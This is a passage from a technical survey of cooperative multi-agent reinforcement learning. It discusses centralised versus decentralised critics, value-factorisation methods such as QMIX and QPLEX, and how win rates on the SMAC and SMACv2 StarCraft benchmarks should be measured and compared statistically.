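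The theorem applies to critics that assign values to actions. Many implementations, including the pseudocode in the 2024 paper, instead learn only the value of a history and replace $Q$ with the reward received plus the estimated value of the next history. In a one-step game, this is the reward received, which depends on the partner's action with either critic. The decentralised critic no longer averages out the partner's behaviour, so the theorem does not guarantee that its gradient is less noisy.

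### What the state leaves out

COMA and MADDPG, two early methods with centralised critics, popularised giving the critic the true state. The state is usually compact and removes all uncertainty about the world. But a critic that receives only the state has to average over every history that could have led to that state.

This is why the state critic misjudged the tiger decision. When both agents follow the four-step plan, the last step earns 10.80 on average, wherever the tiger is. The state critic uses this figure as the expected future reward whether agent 1 listens or opens a door at the third step, so the two options differ only in their immediate rewards, −2 for listening and 5.68 for opening. But opening the door moves the tiger and makes the sounds agent 2 heard earlier useless. Agent 2 is not informed of this and may still act on them. The state critic cannot account for that loss,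 just as $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$ could not account for the benefit of listening.

Lyu and colleagues prove that such errors are possible by considering two joint histories with the same joint belief. A policy may act differently after each history, so the two histories can have different values. The average of the state critic's values, weighted by the joint belief, is the same for both, so it cannot be correct for both when their values differ. The tiger histories for which value functions over joint beliefs failed are examples.

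Their example is a version of the tiger problem in which opening a door ends the run. Each agent listens twice and then opens the door indicated by its own two sounds, or a random door if those sounds disagree. The expected return is −16.175, but a state critic that isn't given the time step values the first round of listening at −18.175. The agents open a door on one in three steps of a run, so this critic's estimate is based on a one-in-three chance that they will open a door next. At that rate they would listen three times on average instead of twice, which accounts for the extra −2.

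The error can be much larger later in the run. If both agents have heard "left" twice, listening once more before opening a door has a value of 17.93, but the state critic's value is still −18.175. The paper gives 19.93 instead of 17.93 because it leaves out the penalty for listening.

The 2024 paper shows that errors in individual values do not always cancel out in the gradient. It considers policies with a separate parameter for each pair of a history and an action. Each component of the gradient is then proportional to the average value of one action, so an error in that value is also an error in the gradient. An arithmetic error undermines the paper's numerical example. The state critic's average value should be about −0.87, not 4.465, and the corrected figure matches the history-based value apart from rounding. The example concerns opening a door, which ends the run, so the state is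 enough to determine the reward. The general proof does not depend on this example, and the gradients do differ for the decision in the four-step problem.

A state critic adds no bias if its values average to the correct ones, but it can still add noise. Suppose a customer is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and a barista who doesn't know which earns 1 for serving the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. Serving tea has a history value of 0, but its state value is 1 or −1, depending on what the customer wants. Lyu and colleagues prove that whenever state values are unbiased, the state critic's gradient is at least as noisy as the joint-history critic's. An exact state critic therefore never has both lower bias and lower variance than an exact joint-history critic.

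Adding the joint history to the state removes the bias. For a fixed joint history, averaging over the possible states gives

$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(h,s,a)\mid h\big],$$

and the same averaging argument as before shows that the expected gradient is correct. This critic estimates the same quantity as the exact recursion for a joint policy, which also needed both the state and the joint history. It has the noisiest gradient of the unbiased critics, because its values also vary with a state that the agents cannot see.

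### What happened in training

Lyu and her co-authors tested the critics on a range of standard tasks, usually with 20 training runs per method. Decentralised and joint-history critics did about equally well on most of them, as their equal expected gradients would suggest. Where they differed, the decentralised critic was usually more reliable:

- In the tiger problem, agents trained with a joint-history critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door at the first step, which earns −15 on average. Agents with decentralised critics did better.
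- In Cleaner, two agents earn rewards for visiting new cells of a maze with two separate routes. They should split up, but with a joint-history critic both took the longer route.
- In three navigation tasks, where agents mostly head for their own targets and only briefly have to avoid each other, some runs with a joint-history critic failed to reach the best solution. Runs with decentralised critics reached it consistently.
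- In Capture Target, agents must catch a moving target at the same moment. As the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12 cells, the joint-history critic fell behind.

Lyu and colleagues attribute these failures to noisier gradients. The Capture Target result supports this, since a larger grid gives each agent more possible observations to average over. However, a larger grid also gives the joint-history critic more to learn, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

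State critics did better than their theoretical flaws would suggest. When Lyu and colleagues trained COMA with different critics on StarCraft combat scenarios, the state critic did best in most of them. Agents there see nearby units, and distant ones rarely affect what they should do, so remembering the past adds little. In Move Box, agents trained with the state critic reached the target worth 100, which agents trained with history-based critics had missed. The state critic's bias happened to push them out of a poor local optimum. The bias did not help in a recycling task, where each robot sees only its own battery and large items need two robots, and no critic taught the robots to collect the large items.

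Predator and Prey, in which a team chases a moving target, provides the clearest evidence for training with both the joint history and the state. Over 20 runs per method, agents trained with both did clearly better than agents trained with either alone, especially late in training. The state critic's results suggested that its bias was keeping the policies from converging. The paper reports learning curves but no final scores, so the results support a ranking of the methods more than an estimate of how much they differ. The 2021 paper had found little difference between decentralised and joint-history critics on the same task.

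The critic with the noisiest gradient did best, which is the opposite of what the variance results alone would predict. Those results assume exact critics, but in practice the critics also have to be learned.

### The case for centralised critics

A decentralised critic has to learn an average over the actions of partners whose policies keep changing. In the Morning Game, cereal is worth 1.5 to agent 1 while agent 2 chooses milk half the time. If agent 2 learns to choose milk 90% of the time, cereal is worth 2.7, and the decentralised critic will be wrong until it has trained on enough new episodes. A centralised critic learns after a few samples that cereal earns 3 with milk and 0 with vodka, and those values stay correct. In longer tasks its values do change with the agents' future behaviour, but it still does not have to average over the partners' current actions.

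The choice is therefore a trade-off between errors in the critic and noise in the policy updates. Lyu and colleagues recommend combining joint history and state as the default for an unfamiliar task, but recommend decentralised critics when no simulator is available for centralised training. In the combined critic, the state provides a compact description of the world, while the history keeps the critic's values consistent with the information available to the agents. The joint history grows with every agent added, which makes a centralised critic harder to learn in large teams.

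The practical record is similarly mixed. MAPPO, a widely used method with a centralised critic, limits how far each update can change the probability of an action. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and $A$ is the estimated advantage, each sample contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. A lucky sample therefore has limited influence. IPPO uses the same rule with a critic based on one agent's history. According to Amato, both perform very well on standard benchmarks and usually about equally well. A version of MAPPO whose designers selected only the relevant features for the critic could outperform both, so the choice of information may matter more than the amount.

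### Privileged information and limited memory

Privileged information is information available during training but not during execution. Much of the recent theory about it concerns single agents. In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) study an agent that keeps a limited memory $z$ instead of its full history. They compare a critic that receives only $z$ with one that also receives the state.

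Limited memory can merge histories that lead to different beliefs, which is called aliasing. Suppose a single agent in the tiger problem listens twice but remembers only the last sound, "left". From that memory alone, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. Given the full history, the probability is 0.97 if the first sound was also "left" and 0.5 if it was "right". Aliasing causes problems when the critic bootstraps, because bootstrapping treats $z$ as a summary of everything relevant about the past.

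For a critic that looks $m$ steps ahead before using its own estimate, the extra term in the error bound is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\bigg\|\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{km}\,\big\|\hat b_{km}-b_{km}\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\Big]\bigg\|.$$

Here $b$ is the belief given the full history, and $\hat b$ is the belief given only the memory. The inner norm is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, which in the example is 0.12 or 0.35, depending on the first sound. The outer norm averages over the starting memories.

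Adding the state removes this term, because the state and the memory together determine the probabilities of the next state and memory. Bootstrapping from them is therefore sound. The exact equations for finite-state controllers pair the state with the controllers' nodes for the same reason.

Adding the state can also leave a larger error in the policy update than the memory-only critic does, because the update has to fit advantages that vary with a state the policy does not receive. Lambrechts and colleagues also assume linear critics and a fixed rule for updating the memory. They compare upper bounds on the error, so their result explains how the state can help but does not prove that it always does. When the partners' policies are fixed, the partners are part of the environment, so the result applies directly to a single learning agent but not to a team whose members all learn at once.

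A critic may not need the whole state. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, show that any privileged signal dependent on the state can inform the critic without biasing the gradient. They propose choosing signals before training with a test of statistical dependence, and testing them after training by how much they improve the critic's predictions. In their experiments, well-chosen signals matched or outperformed the full state.

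Privileged information is riskier when it shapes the policy directly. Some early methods trained an agent to imitate an expert that sees the state. In the tiger problem, such an expert opens the treasure door without ever listening, so an agent that copies it but can't see the tiger has to guess which door to open. Lambrechts and colleagues cite later work that avoids this problem by restricting the expert to behaviour the agent can usefully imitate.

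Other methods use the state to help an agent learn a better memory, ideally one that encodes its belief. Lambrechts and colleagues also cite a 2024 algorithm by Cai, Liu and others that approximates the belief during training, with a guarantee on how much data it needs. A belief is enough for a single agent's policy and critic. In a team, only the critic could receive the joint belief, and a critic given nothing else would have the same flaw as a state critic.

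## Joint value functions assembled from individual ones

Unlike actor-critic methods, which learn a policy and a critic separately, value-based methods learn only values, and an agent takes the action with the highest value. A table of joint action values quickly becomes too large as the team grows. If each of ten agents has the three actions of the tiger problem, the table needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 entries for every joint history, and the number of joint histories also grows exponentially with the number of agents. A separate table for each agent would need only three entries per private history.

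An agent could not use the joint table anyway, because it would need the joint history to find the right row. Value factorisation methods therefore learn one function $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ per agent and combine them into a joint value during training. At execution, each agent keeps only its own function.

### When separate choices make the best joint choice

This works if the agents' own best actions together form the best joint action:

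$$\arg\max_a Q(h,a)=\big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(h_1,a_1),\dots,\arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(h_n,a_n)\big)$$

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) named this condition individual-global-max (IGM) in *QTRAN*. IGM also speeds up training, because bootstrapping here requires the value of the best next joint action. With ten agents and three actions each, IGM lets the algorithm find that action with 30 evaluations instead of 59,049.

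Only the joint value is compared with rewards, so the individual functions rank an agent's actions but do not estimate a return. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore call them utilities in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. If the joint value is a sum, adding 5 to all of agent 1's utilities and subtracting 5 from all of agent 2's changes neither the joint value nor either agent's ranking of its actions. The size of an agent's utility therefore does not measure its contribution to the team.

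### From a sum to the full class

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced the simplest combination, known as VDN:

$$Q(h,a)=\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

A sum satisfies IGM because each agent can maximise its own term, but it cannot represent the values of many simple tasks. Suppose two agents earn 1 if both push a box and 0 otherwise. The best-fitting sum is 0.75 when both push, 0.25 when only one does and −0.25 when neither does. All these values are wrong, but both agents still choose to push.

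*QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a mixing network $f_s$ that never decreases when a utility increases:

$$Q(h,s,a)=f_s\big(Q_1(h_1,a_1),\dots,Q_n(h_n,a_n)\big),\qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0$$

Keeping the network's weights non-negative guarantees this property. Other networks generate those weights from the true state $s$, so the joint value can rise or fall freely with the state. QMIX can represent the box task exactly because pushing is never worse than waiting, whatever the partner does.

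Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, cover every function that satisfies IGM. They split each utility into its maximum over the agent's actions, $V_i(h_i)$, and an advantage $A_i(h_i,a_i)$, which is the utility minus that maximum. The advantage is zero for the agent's best action and negative for the rest. The joint value is

$$Q(h,a)=\sum_i\big[w_i(h)V_i(h_i)+b_i(h)\big]+\sum_i\lambda_i(h,a)\,w_i(h)\,A_i(h_i,a_i),$$

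where $w_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are positive. The second sum is zero if every agent takes its own best action and negative otherwise, so IGM always holds. Since $\lambda_i$ depends on the whole joint action, the size of the loss can be anything.

Baisero and colleagues show that a shorter formula covers the same class:

$$Q(h,a)=w(h,a)\sum_i A_i(h_i,a_i)+b(h),\qquad w(h,a)>0$$

In a five-against-five StarCraft task, a mixer built on this formula had about 20,000 parameters, compared with 135,000 for QPLEX's mixer. Across nine such tasks, the smaller mixer achieved similar or slightly higher returns than QPLEX and trained more stably.

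QTRAN takes another route. It learns an unrestricted joint value $Q$ alongside the utilities and a correction $V(h)$, and penalises violations of

$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)-Q(h,a)+V(h)\;\begin{cases}=0 & \text{if every agent takes its own best action,}\\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If this condition holds exactly, so does IGM, but a penalty in the training loss enforces the condition only approximately. Amato also notes that nobody has proved that QTRAN can represent every function satisfying IGM. In tests by Wang and colleagues, QTRAN did well on small matrix games but did worst of all the methods on StarCraft tasks.

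### A game that punishes miscoordination

Son and colleagues compared the methods on a one-step game with these payoffs:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If the joint value is a sum of individual values, the values of (A, A) and (B, B) must add up to the same total as those of (A, B) and (B, A). In this game the totals are 8 and −24, so a sum cannot represent it exactly. A monotone mixer must rank an agent's actions in the same order whatever its partner does, and *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a monotonic payoff by this condition. This game does not meet it, because A is better than B by 20 if the partner chooses A and worse by 12 if the partner chooses B.

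The full class can represent these payoffs. In the shorter formula, each agent's advantage is 0 for A and −1 for B or C, and $b=8$, which is the value when both agents choose A. A weight of 20 when only one agent chooses A gives 8 − 20 = −12, and a weight of 4 when neither does gives 8 − 4 × 2 = 0.

After 20,000 steps of random play, VDN and QMIX both learned utilities that led one agent to choose B and the other C, for a payoff of 0. QTRAN's agents both chose A and earned 8. The table compares the fitted values, including the best fit that any monotone mixer could achieve:

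| Joint action | Payoff | Sum | QMIX as trained | Best monotone fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 8 | −6.2 | −8 | 8 |
| Only one chooses A | −12 | −4.9 | −8 | −6 |
| Neither chooses A | 0 | −3.6 | 0 | −6 |
| Total squared error | | 455 | 320 | 288 |

The last column shows that the monotone function with the smallest error still ranks A first, even though it cannot represent this game exactly. QMIX therefore failed because training stopped at a worse fit, and not because its mixer is monotone, which is the usual explanation. When the partner chooses at random, A averages −5.33 while B and C average −4, so early updates favour B and C, much as they favoured C in the Climb Game.

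Wang and colleagues also used a harder version, in which (B, B) and (C, C) have a payoff of 6 instead of 0. QPLEX and QTRAN found the payoff of 8, but VDN and QMIX did not. The monotone restriction itself causes this failure, because any monotone fit that ranks A first for both agents has a squared error of at least 486, while one that ranks A last can have an error of only 344.

*Weighted QMIX* (2020) keeps the monotone mixer but gives more weight in the loss to joint actions that seem better than the current choice. If every joint action except (A, A) has a weight of 0.1 in the harder game, the best monotone fit ranks A first. The other values remain wrong, but the agents need only the ranking to choose their actions. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate which joint actions should get more weight. The algorithm also reached 8 in this game.

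The same problem arises in tasks with many steps. Son and colleagues tested agents on a chase in which predators receive a reward of 1 for catching prey together and a penalty if one catches it alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, agents trained with VDN or QMIX learned to run away from the prey.

It may be possible to drop the restrictions altogether. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, trained an unrestricted mixer on a difficult matrix game. With purely random data, the mixer can fit every payoff perfectly and still leave the agents with the wrong utilities. But when the agents mostly took their own preferred actions, training consistently found the best joint action.

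The paper's explanation of this result does not hold, because it treats a perfect fit with the wrong utilities as an unstable saddle point that training would escape by reducing the loss. The loss is a weighted sum of squares and is already zero at a perfect fit, so it cannot be reduced. The experiments still suggest that exploration matters as much as the form of the mixer.

### What private histories rule out

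In a one-step game with a single best joint action, the full class can represent any payoffs. This is not true when agents have private histories, because an agent's utilities must be the same across joint histories it cannot tell apart.

In the last step of the best three-step tiger plan, the agents open different doors and lose 100 if agent 1 heard "left" twice and agent 2 heard "right" twice. If both listened at this joint history, they would lose only 2. IGM requires the joint value to be highest for the joint action that the agents' utilities select, so a function that satisfies IGM cannot give all nine joint actions their true values here and still produce the optimal plan.

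The size of the resulting error depends on the training data. If all nine joint actions are equally common, the best fit assigns −33 to opening different doors. If each agent follows the plan but acts at random 5% of the time, it assigns −95.5, which is much closer to the true value. But it also assigns −95.5 to both agents listening, although that is worth −2.

Similar errors occur when one agent is ready to open a door and the other is not. Averaged over the histories that the plan produces, the fitted values of the last step are:

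| Training data | Fitted value | Actual value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| All joint actions equally common | 13.69 | 9.19 |
| Each agent acts at random 5% of the time | 9.42 | 9.19 |

These figures assume the widest possible class, unlimited data and a perfect fit, so the error comes entirely from requiring a joint value to agree with choices the agents make separately.

### The true state in the mixer

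Theoretical work on factorisation usually assumes that the mixer receives histories, but most implementations give it the true state. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether using the state is sound. A critic that sees only the state can favour the wrong action, and a mixer might seem to have the same flaw.

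The agents do not know the state, so the appropriate condition averages over it:

$$\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(h,s,a)\mid h\big]=\big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(h_1,a_1),\dots,\arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(h_n,a_n)\big)$$

Marchesini and colleagues prove that in QMIX and QPLEX, the agents' own best actions also form the best joint action when the joint values are averaged over states. For any fixed state, the positive weights make the agents' own best actions the best joint action. The state changes the joint values, but this joint action is the same in every state because the utilities depend only on histories. It is therefore also best on average over the states, whatever their probabilities.

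The proof does not extend to weighted QMIX, whose theory assumes that agents see the state. QPLEX can no longer represent the full class if its weights depend on the state instead of the joint history. The result also does not show that training with the state leads to good utilities, since the state affects the errors used to learn them.

The learned value can still differ from the return of the executed policy. Suppose that agent 2 has heard one sound from each side and will listen at the last step of the tiger plan. If agent 1 heard "left" twice, the team earns 9 when the tiger is on the left and −101 when it is on the right. If agent 1 heard "right" twice, these rewards are reversed. In QMIX and the state-based version of QPLEX, agent 1's history affects the joint value of the chosen actions only through its highest utility, and a higher utility never lowers that joint value in any state.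 Both methods must therefore rank the two histories in the same order wherever the tiger is, so they cannot learn the plan's true returns.

In experiments, the state turned out to be less useful than its popularity suggests. Marchesini and colleagues replaced it with random noise or a row of zeros in a StarCraft-style battle with 15 units on each side. After they tuned the settings for each input, the average returns, on a scale from 0 to 20, were:

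| Input to the mixer | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 15.8 | 16.2 |
| Random noise | 14.5 | 18.0 |
| Zeros | 14.7 | 18.3 |

QPLEX did better without any information about the state and QMIX did slightly worse, although QPLEX's result with the state varied widely between runs. The tuned comparison covers only one battle, and noise clearly harmed QMIX before the extra tuning. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that an uninformative input may help by making the agents explore more.

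They also tested a box-pushing task on a 30 by 30 grid, where each of two agents sees only the cell in front of it. Moving a large box to the goal together earns 100, and moving a small box alone earns 10. With the existing methods, the agents wandered until one delivered a small box. A new method, DuelMIX, learns each agent's value and advantages separately and gives the mixer both the joint history and the state. Its agents went straight to the small boxes and pushed them to the goal at the same time, but did not learn to move the large one. DuelMIX can represent every function that satisfies the condition, but this did not guarantee a good policy.

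### Judging a finished policy by its learned value

A learned joint value can't replace running the team to measure its return. In the matrix game, the sum assigns −3.6 to a joint action whose reward is 0, while in the tiger example the fitted value is up to 4.5 too high. A learned joint value is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the policy's return, and it gives no information about the best achievable return.

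The error can also grow without limit. Wang and colleagues trained several methods on a task with two states and two agents with two actions each, using random exploration. The best discounted return was about 63. The joint values learned by VDN and QMIX diverged, while those learned by QPLEX and QTRAN converged to the correct value.

A joint value function can be accurate for the action the agents chose and still undervalue a better one. In the matrix game, QMIX correctly valued the action it chose at about 0, but it valued an alternative whose true payoff is 8 at −8. An evaluator who compared these values would wrongly conclude that the agents had chosen well. To find out what the other action would have been worth, the evaluator has to make the agents take it in a simulator and measure the result.

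The learned value is more useful for finding faults in training. An evaluator can switch off exploration, run the agents on their private histories alone, and compare their average discounted return with the learned joint value at the start. A difference larger than the sampling error shows that the value function does not match the policies the agents will execute.

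## StarCraft skirmishes: what a benchmark win rate measures

Researchers usually compare learning methods by running the trained teams on a shared benchmark. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, which became the most popular benchmark for cooperative teams. It consists of 14 small battles in the video game StarCraft II, and a team's score is the share of battles it wins.

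### One agent per soldier

A StarCraft player normally runs an economy and commands a whole army. SMAC keeps only the fighting and gives each unit of one army its own agent. A script built into the game controls the enemy. The armies are fixed for each map and range from two units against one to 27 marines against 30.

An agent sees only what lies within a distance of 9. It observes the position, health, shield and type of each unit there, and optionally the terrain and its teammates' last actions. A teammate out of sight looks the same as a dead one. Each agent can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy within a distance of 6. The agents cannot send messages. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

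Samvelyan and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps, switched off exploration and ran 32 test battles. These are some of their win rates, in per cent, for two methods that factorise the joint value and for a script that sees the whole map and always attacks the nearest enemy:

| Battle | VDN | QMIX | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 84 | 97 | 42 |
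| 5 marines against 6 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings in a corridor | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agents train on a reward that differs from the win rate. By default, they earn one point per hit point of damage, 10 per kill and 200 for winning, rescaled so that a perfect battle earns about 20. Return and win rate can therefore rank teams differently. A marine has 45 hit points, so killing five of six marines and then losing earns about 10.4. A team that does this every time has a higher return than one that wins half its battles and does no damage in the rest, which averages 10. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar mismatch on SMAC's successor and argues that return is the better measure because the agents maximise it. Someone who cares only about winning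 would prefer the win rate, which is also the expected return when the only reward is 1 per victory.

### Agents that see little more than a clock

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether SMAC's agents need their observations. They trained teams whose policies received only the agent's identity and the time step. Such policies are called open-loop because nothing that happens in the battle feeds back into them. The critic or mixing network still had the full state during training.

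With MAPPO, open-loop teams did as well as normal ones on four maps, including both stalker and zealot battles in the table, which QMIX had won 97% and 99% of the time in 2019. On several others, such as 27 marines against 30, they did clearly worse than normal teams but still won often. The open-loop approach failed with both MAPPO and QMIX on only four maps, including the corridor and five marines against six.

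The agents still received some information about the enemy, because Ellis and colleagues left SMAC's action mask on. The mask shows each agent which actions are currently allowed, and an attack is allowed only if the enemy is in range. An agent that prefers to attack enemy 1, then enemy 2, and otherwise walks east will therefore react when an enemy comes into range, and several such agents will concentrate their fire. The experiment shows that agents can win many battles without the rest of their observations, which is still a serious problem for a benchmark of partial observability.

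The original battles contain little chance. If a battle always starts the same way and its course depends only on the agents' actions, every agent can know in advance where everyone will be. The best plan is then a fixed list of actions, with 480 entries for eight agents and 60 steps. Pooling the agents' observations would not improve the result, and the best decentralised policy would do as well as the best central controller. Finding a good list can still be difficult, but not because agents have private information.

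In a second test that supports this, Ellis and colleagues trained a network to predict the joint values of a finished QMIX team, first with all the usual inputs and then with every feature hidden. Hiding the features increased the typical error by at most 7% of the average value on any SMAC map they tested.

### What SMACv2 changed

SMACv2 draws each team's unit types and starting positions at random for every battle. It also replaces the uniform sight and attack ranges with ones closer to the game's own. Its 15 scenarios cover the game's three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, with 5 to 20 agents.

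The open-loop policy learned nothing useful on any of the SMACv2 scenarios, and hiding all the features now increased the prediction error by at least 12% of the average value. When Ellis and colleagues removed the random starting positions, MAPPO won close to 100% of battles. Much of the added difficulty therefore comes from having to handle many different battles. Agents without memory did worse than agents with it but still learned reasonable policies.

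An agent may need its own observations without needing anything its teammates know. To test whether agents need what their teammates know, Ellis and colleagues added a variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it. A single random draw for each teammate decides whether it can ever see that enemy, with probability $p$ that it can. They also removed the mask of allowed actions, because $p$ made little difference with the mask. With six agents against five enemies, teams came close to solving some scenarios at $p=1$ but struggled to reach even modest win rates at $p=0$. That gap compares what two algorithms happened to learn, rather than the best policies under each condition, so it is not quite the value of information.

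### Memory and teammates in other benchmarks

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, built a game in which good play seems to require a model of one's partners. Each of four agents picks an action and predicts what the others will pick, and the team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions. An agent sees only its two neighbours' previous actions. These are the average scores over ten training runs, first with the original team and then with two members replaced by agents that follow a fixed cycle of actions:

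| Agents | Original team | Two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| With observations and memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| With observations, no memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| No observations, network with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| No observations, network without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Agents that saw nothing did almost as well as the rest, because a team can settle on fixed actions that are easy to predict. Those actions were useless with new partners. But when agents trained with the cycling partners from the start, those with memory learned to work out where each partner was in its cycle, while those that saw nothing failed. The networks could therefore model a partner, but had not needed to when the team could settle on fixed actions.

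A larger audit followed. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained IPPO and MAPPO teams with and without memory on 37 scenarios, with ten runs each. They counted memory as useful if it raised the return significantly and the agents' actions depended on their history. They also estimated how far one agent's history helps to predict a teammate's action once the teammate's own history is known:

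| Benchmark | Memory useful | Teammate's information predictive |
|---|---|---|
| Particle worlds (moving to landmarks, signalling) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original StarCraft maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, randomised maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (robots whose joints are separate agents) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (a card game) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked (shared kitchens) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
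| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Total | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 |

The headline figure of 16 in 37 depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. Sixteen of the 21 failures are in kitchen scenarios, and in five of those the agents can see everything. On SMAX, a fast reimplementation of the StarCraft battles, memory helped on every map.

The gains from memory in SMAX seem to contradict the open-loop results in StarCraft. On the map with three stalkers and five zealots on each side, memory gave one of the largest gains in SMAX, yet agents in StarCraft needed almost none of their observations. This may be because the simulators differ, or because a network with memory can count time steps. An agent that follows a fixed list of actions needs to know its place in the list, and the open-loop agents received the time step directly. A gain from memory therefore doesn't prove that agents remember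 what they saw.

The second column is weaker evidence than the first. An entry is "yes" if the estimate exceeds the average after shuffling the actions, which an estimate from unrelated data would do about half the time. By this rule, the randomised maps show no more dependence on teammates' information than the original ones, although their designers wanted them to require more. Tessera and colleagues also stress that every diagnostic describes the policies these algorithms learned. Memory brought no significant gain in Hanabi, but a better algorithm might find a use for it.

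### Why five runs may not settle a ranking

Training starts from random network weights and the agents explore at random, so two runs of the same method produce different teams. More test battles reduce the sampling error in one trained team's win rate, but only more training runs reduce the error caused by differences between runs. In 2019, a single SMAC run took between 8 and 16 hours.

*MAGIC* (2026) reports results over five runs per method. In the battle of five marines against six, MAPPO won 90.5% on average with a standard deviation of 2.8, and another method, GradPS, won 91.2% with a standard deviation of 2.6. The standard error of the difference is

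$$\sqrt{\frac{2.8^2+2.6^2}{5}}\approx 1.7,$$

and the 95% confidence interval for GradPS's advantage runs from about −3.2 to 4.6 points. Even if GradPS really is better by 0.7, MAPPO would come out ahead in about a third of repeated experiments of this size. It would take around 230 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. The corridor results are another matter. MAGIC, the method the paper proposes, won 83.4% there and MAPPO 54.8%, a gap about ten times its standard error.

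Readers cannot make this calculation for many published comparisons. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. The problem also occurs in single-agent research. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Agarwal and colleagues on Atari games, where several well-known improvements disappeared or reversed once the analysis took uncertainty into account.

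The choice of maps can also change which algorithm scores higher. Across all 14 maps in the 2019 results, QMIX averages 65% and VDN 53%. Gorsane and colleagues picked six of those maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), as many papers do. On these six, VDN averages 59% and QMIX 58%, and a full analysis of the individual runs found no difference in performance between them.

Win rates also depend on tuning. QMIX won 1% of its battles on the corridor map in 2019 and 48% as a baseline in *MAGIC*. Longer training, better settings and changes to the code could all contribute, and *AIR* (2024) warns that results from different versions of StarCraft II are not always comparable. Gorsane and colleagues compared published QMIX scores on one map and still found differences after matching the game version, the training time and every other detail the papers mentioned. If researchers tune their own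 method carefully but run the baseline with old settings, the confidence interval will not account for the difference in tuning, because it covers only the variation between runs.

The rule for choosing a final score can raise the reported win rate by several percentage points. Samvelyan and colleagues took the median win rate over five runs at each test and reported the highest median from the last 250,000 steps, which is about 25 tests. If every team's true win rate stayed at 70% throughout, the reported score would average about 78%, because the rule selects the test where chance raised the median most.

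Gorsane and colleagues propose a standard protocol to deal with these problems:

- Train each method ten times, and give all methods the same budget for tuning.
- Use a fixed set of maps, ideally chosen by the benchmark's designers.
- Take the best joint policy found in training and test it again on 320 episodes.
- Report return as well as win rate, and publish the raw data.
- Summarise results across maps by the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of scores and averages the rest.
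- Give a 95% interval for that mean from a stratified bootstrap, which redraws the runs within each map many times, with replacement, and recalculates the mean each time.

Retesting on 320 episodes removes most of the luck from picking the best policy. Ten runs would still not settle the comparison between MAPPO and GradPS, because the interval would extend about 2.5 percentage points either side of the estimate, but pooling many maps gives a more precise overall comparison.

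### Results in 2026

Learned teams have nearly mastered the easier SMAC maps, while SMACv2 still leaves room. These are some of the average win rates in *MAGIC*, in per cent:

| Battle | QMIX | MAPPO | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 92.4 | 94.1 | 97.8 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 78.5 | 90.5 | 95.6 |
| Corridor | 48.2 | 54.8 | 83.4 |
| SMACv2, 5 Protoss against 5 | 36.8 | 47.5 | 66.5 |

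In *MARL-GPT* (2026), a single model for many tasks won 93% of five-against-five Terran battles in SMACv2 and 74% of Zerg ones. QPLEX, the best of three methods trained on one task at a time, won 70% and 48%. Some other margins are much less certain. In *GRASP* (2026), which compares four methods over three runs each, the top two won an average of 49% and 42% of the five-agent Zerg battles, both with standard deviations of about 8 points.

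### How far from the best possible?

A win rate answers question (a) by estimating how often this joint policy wins on these maps against this script, with each agent acting on its own information.
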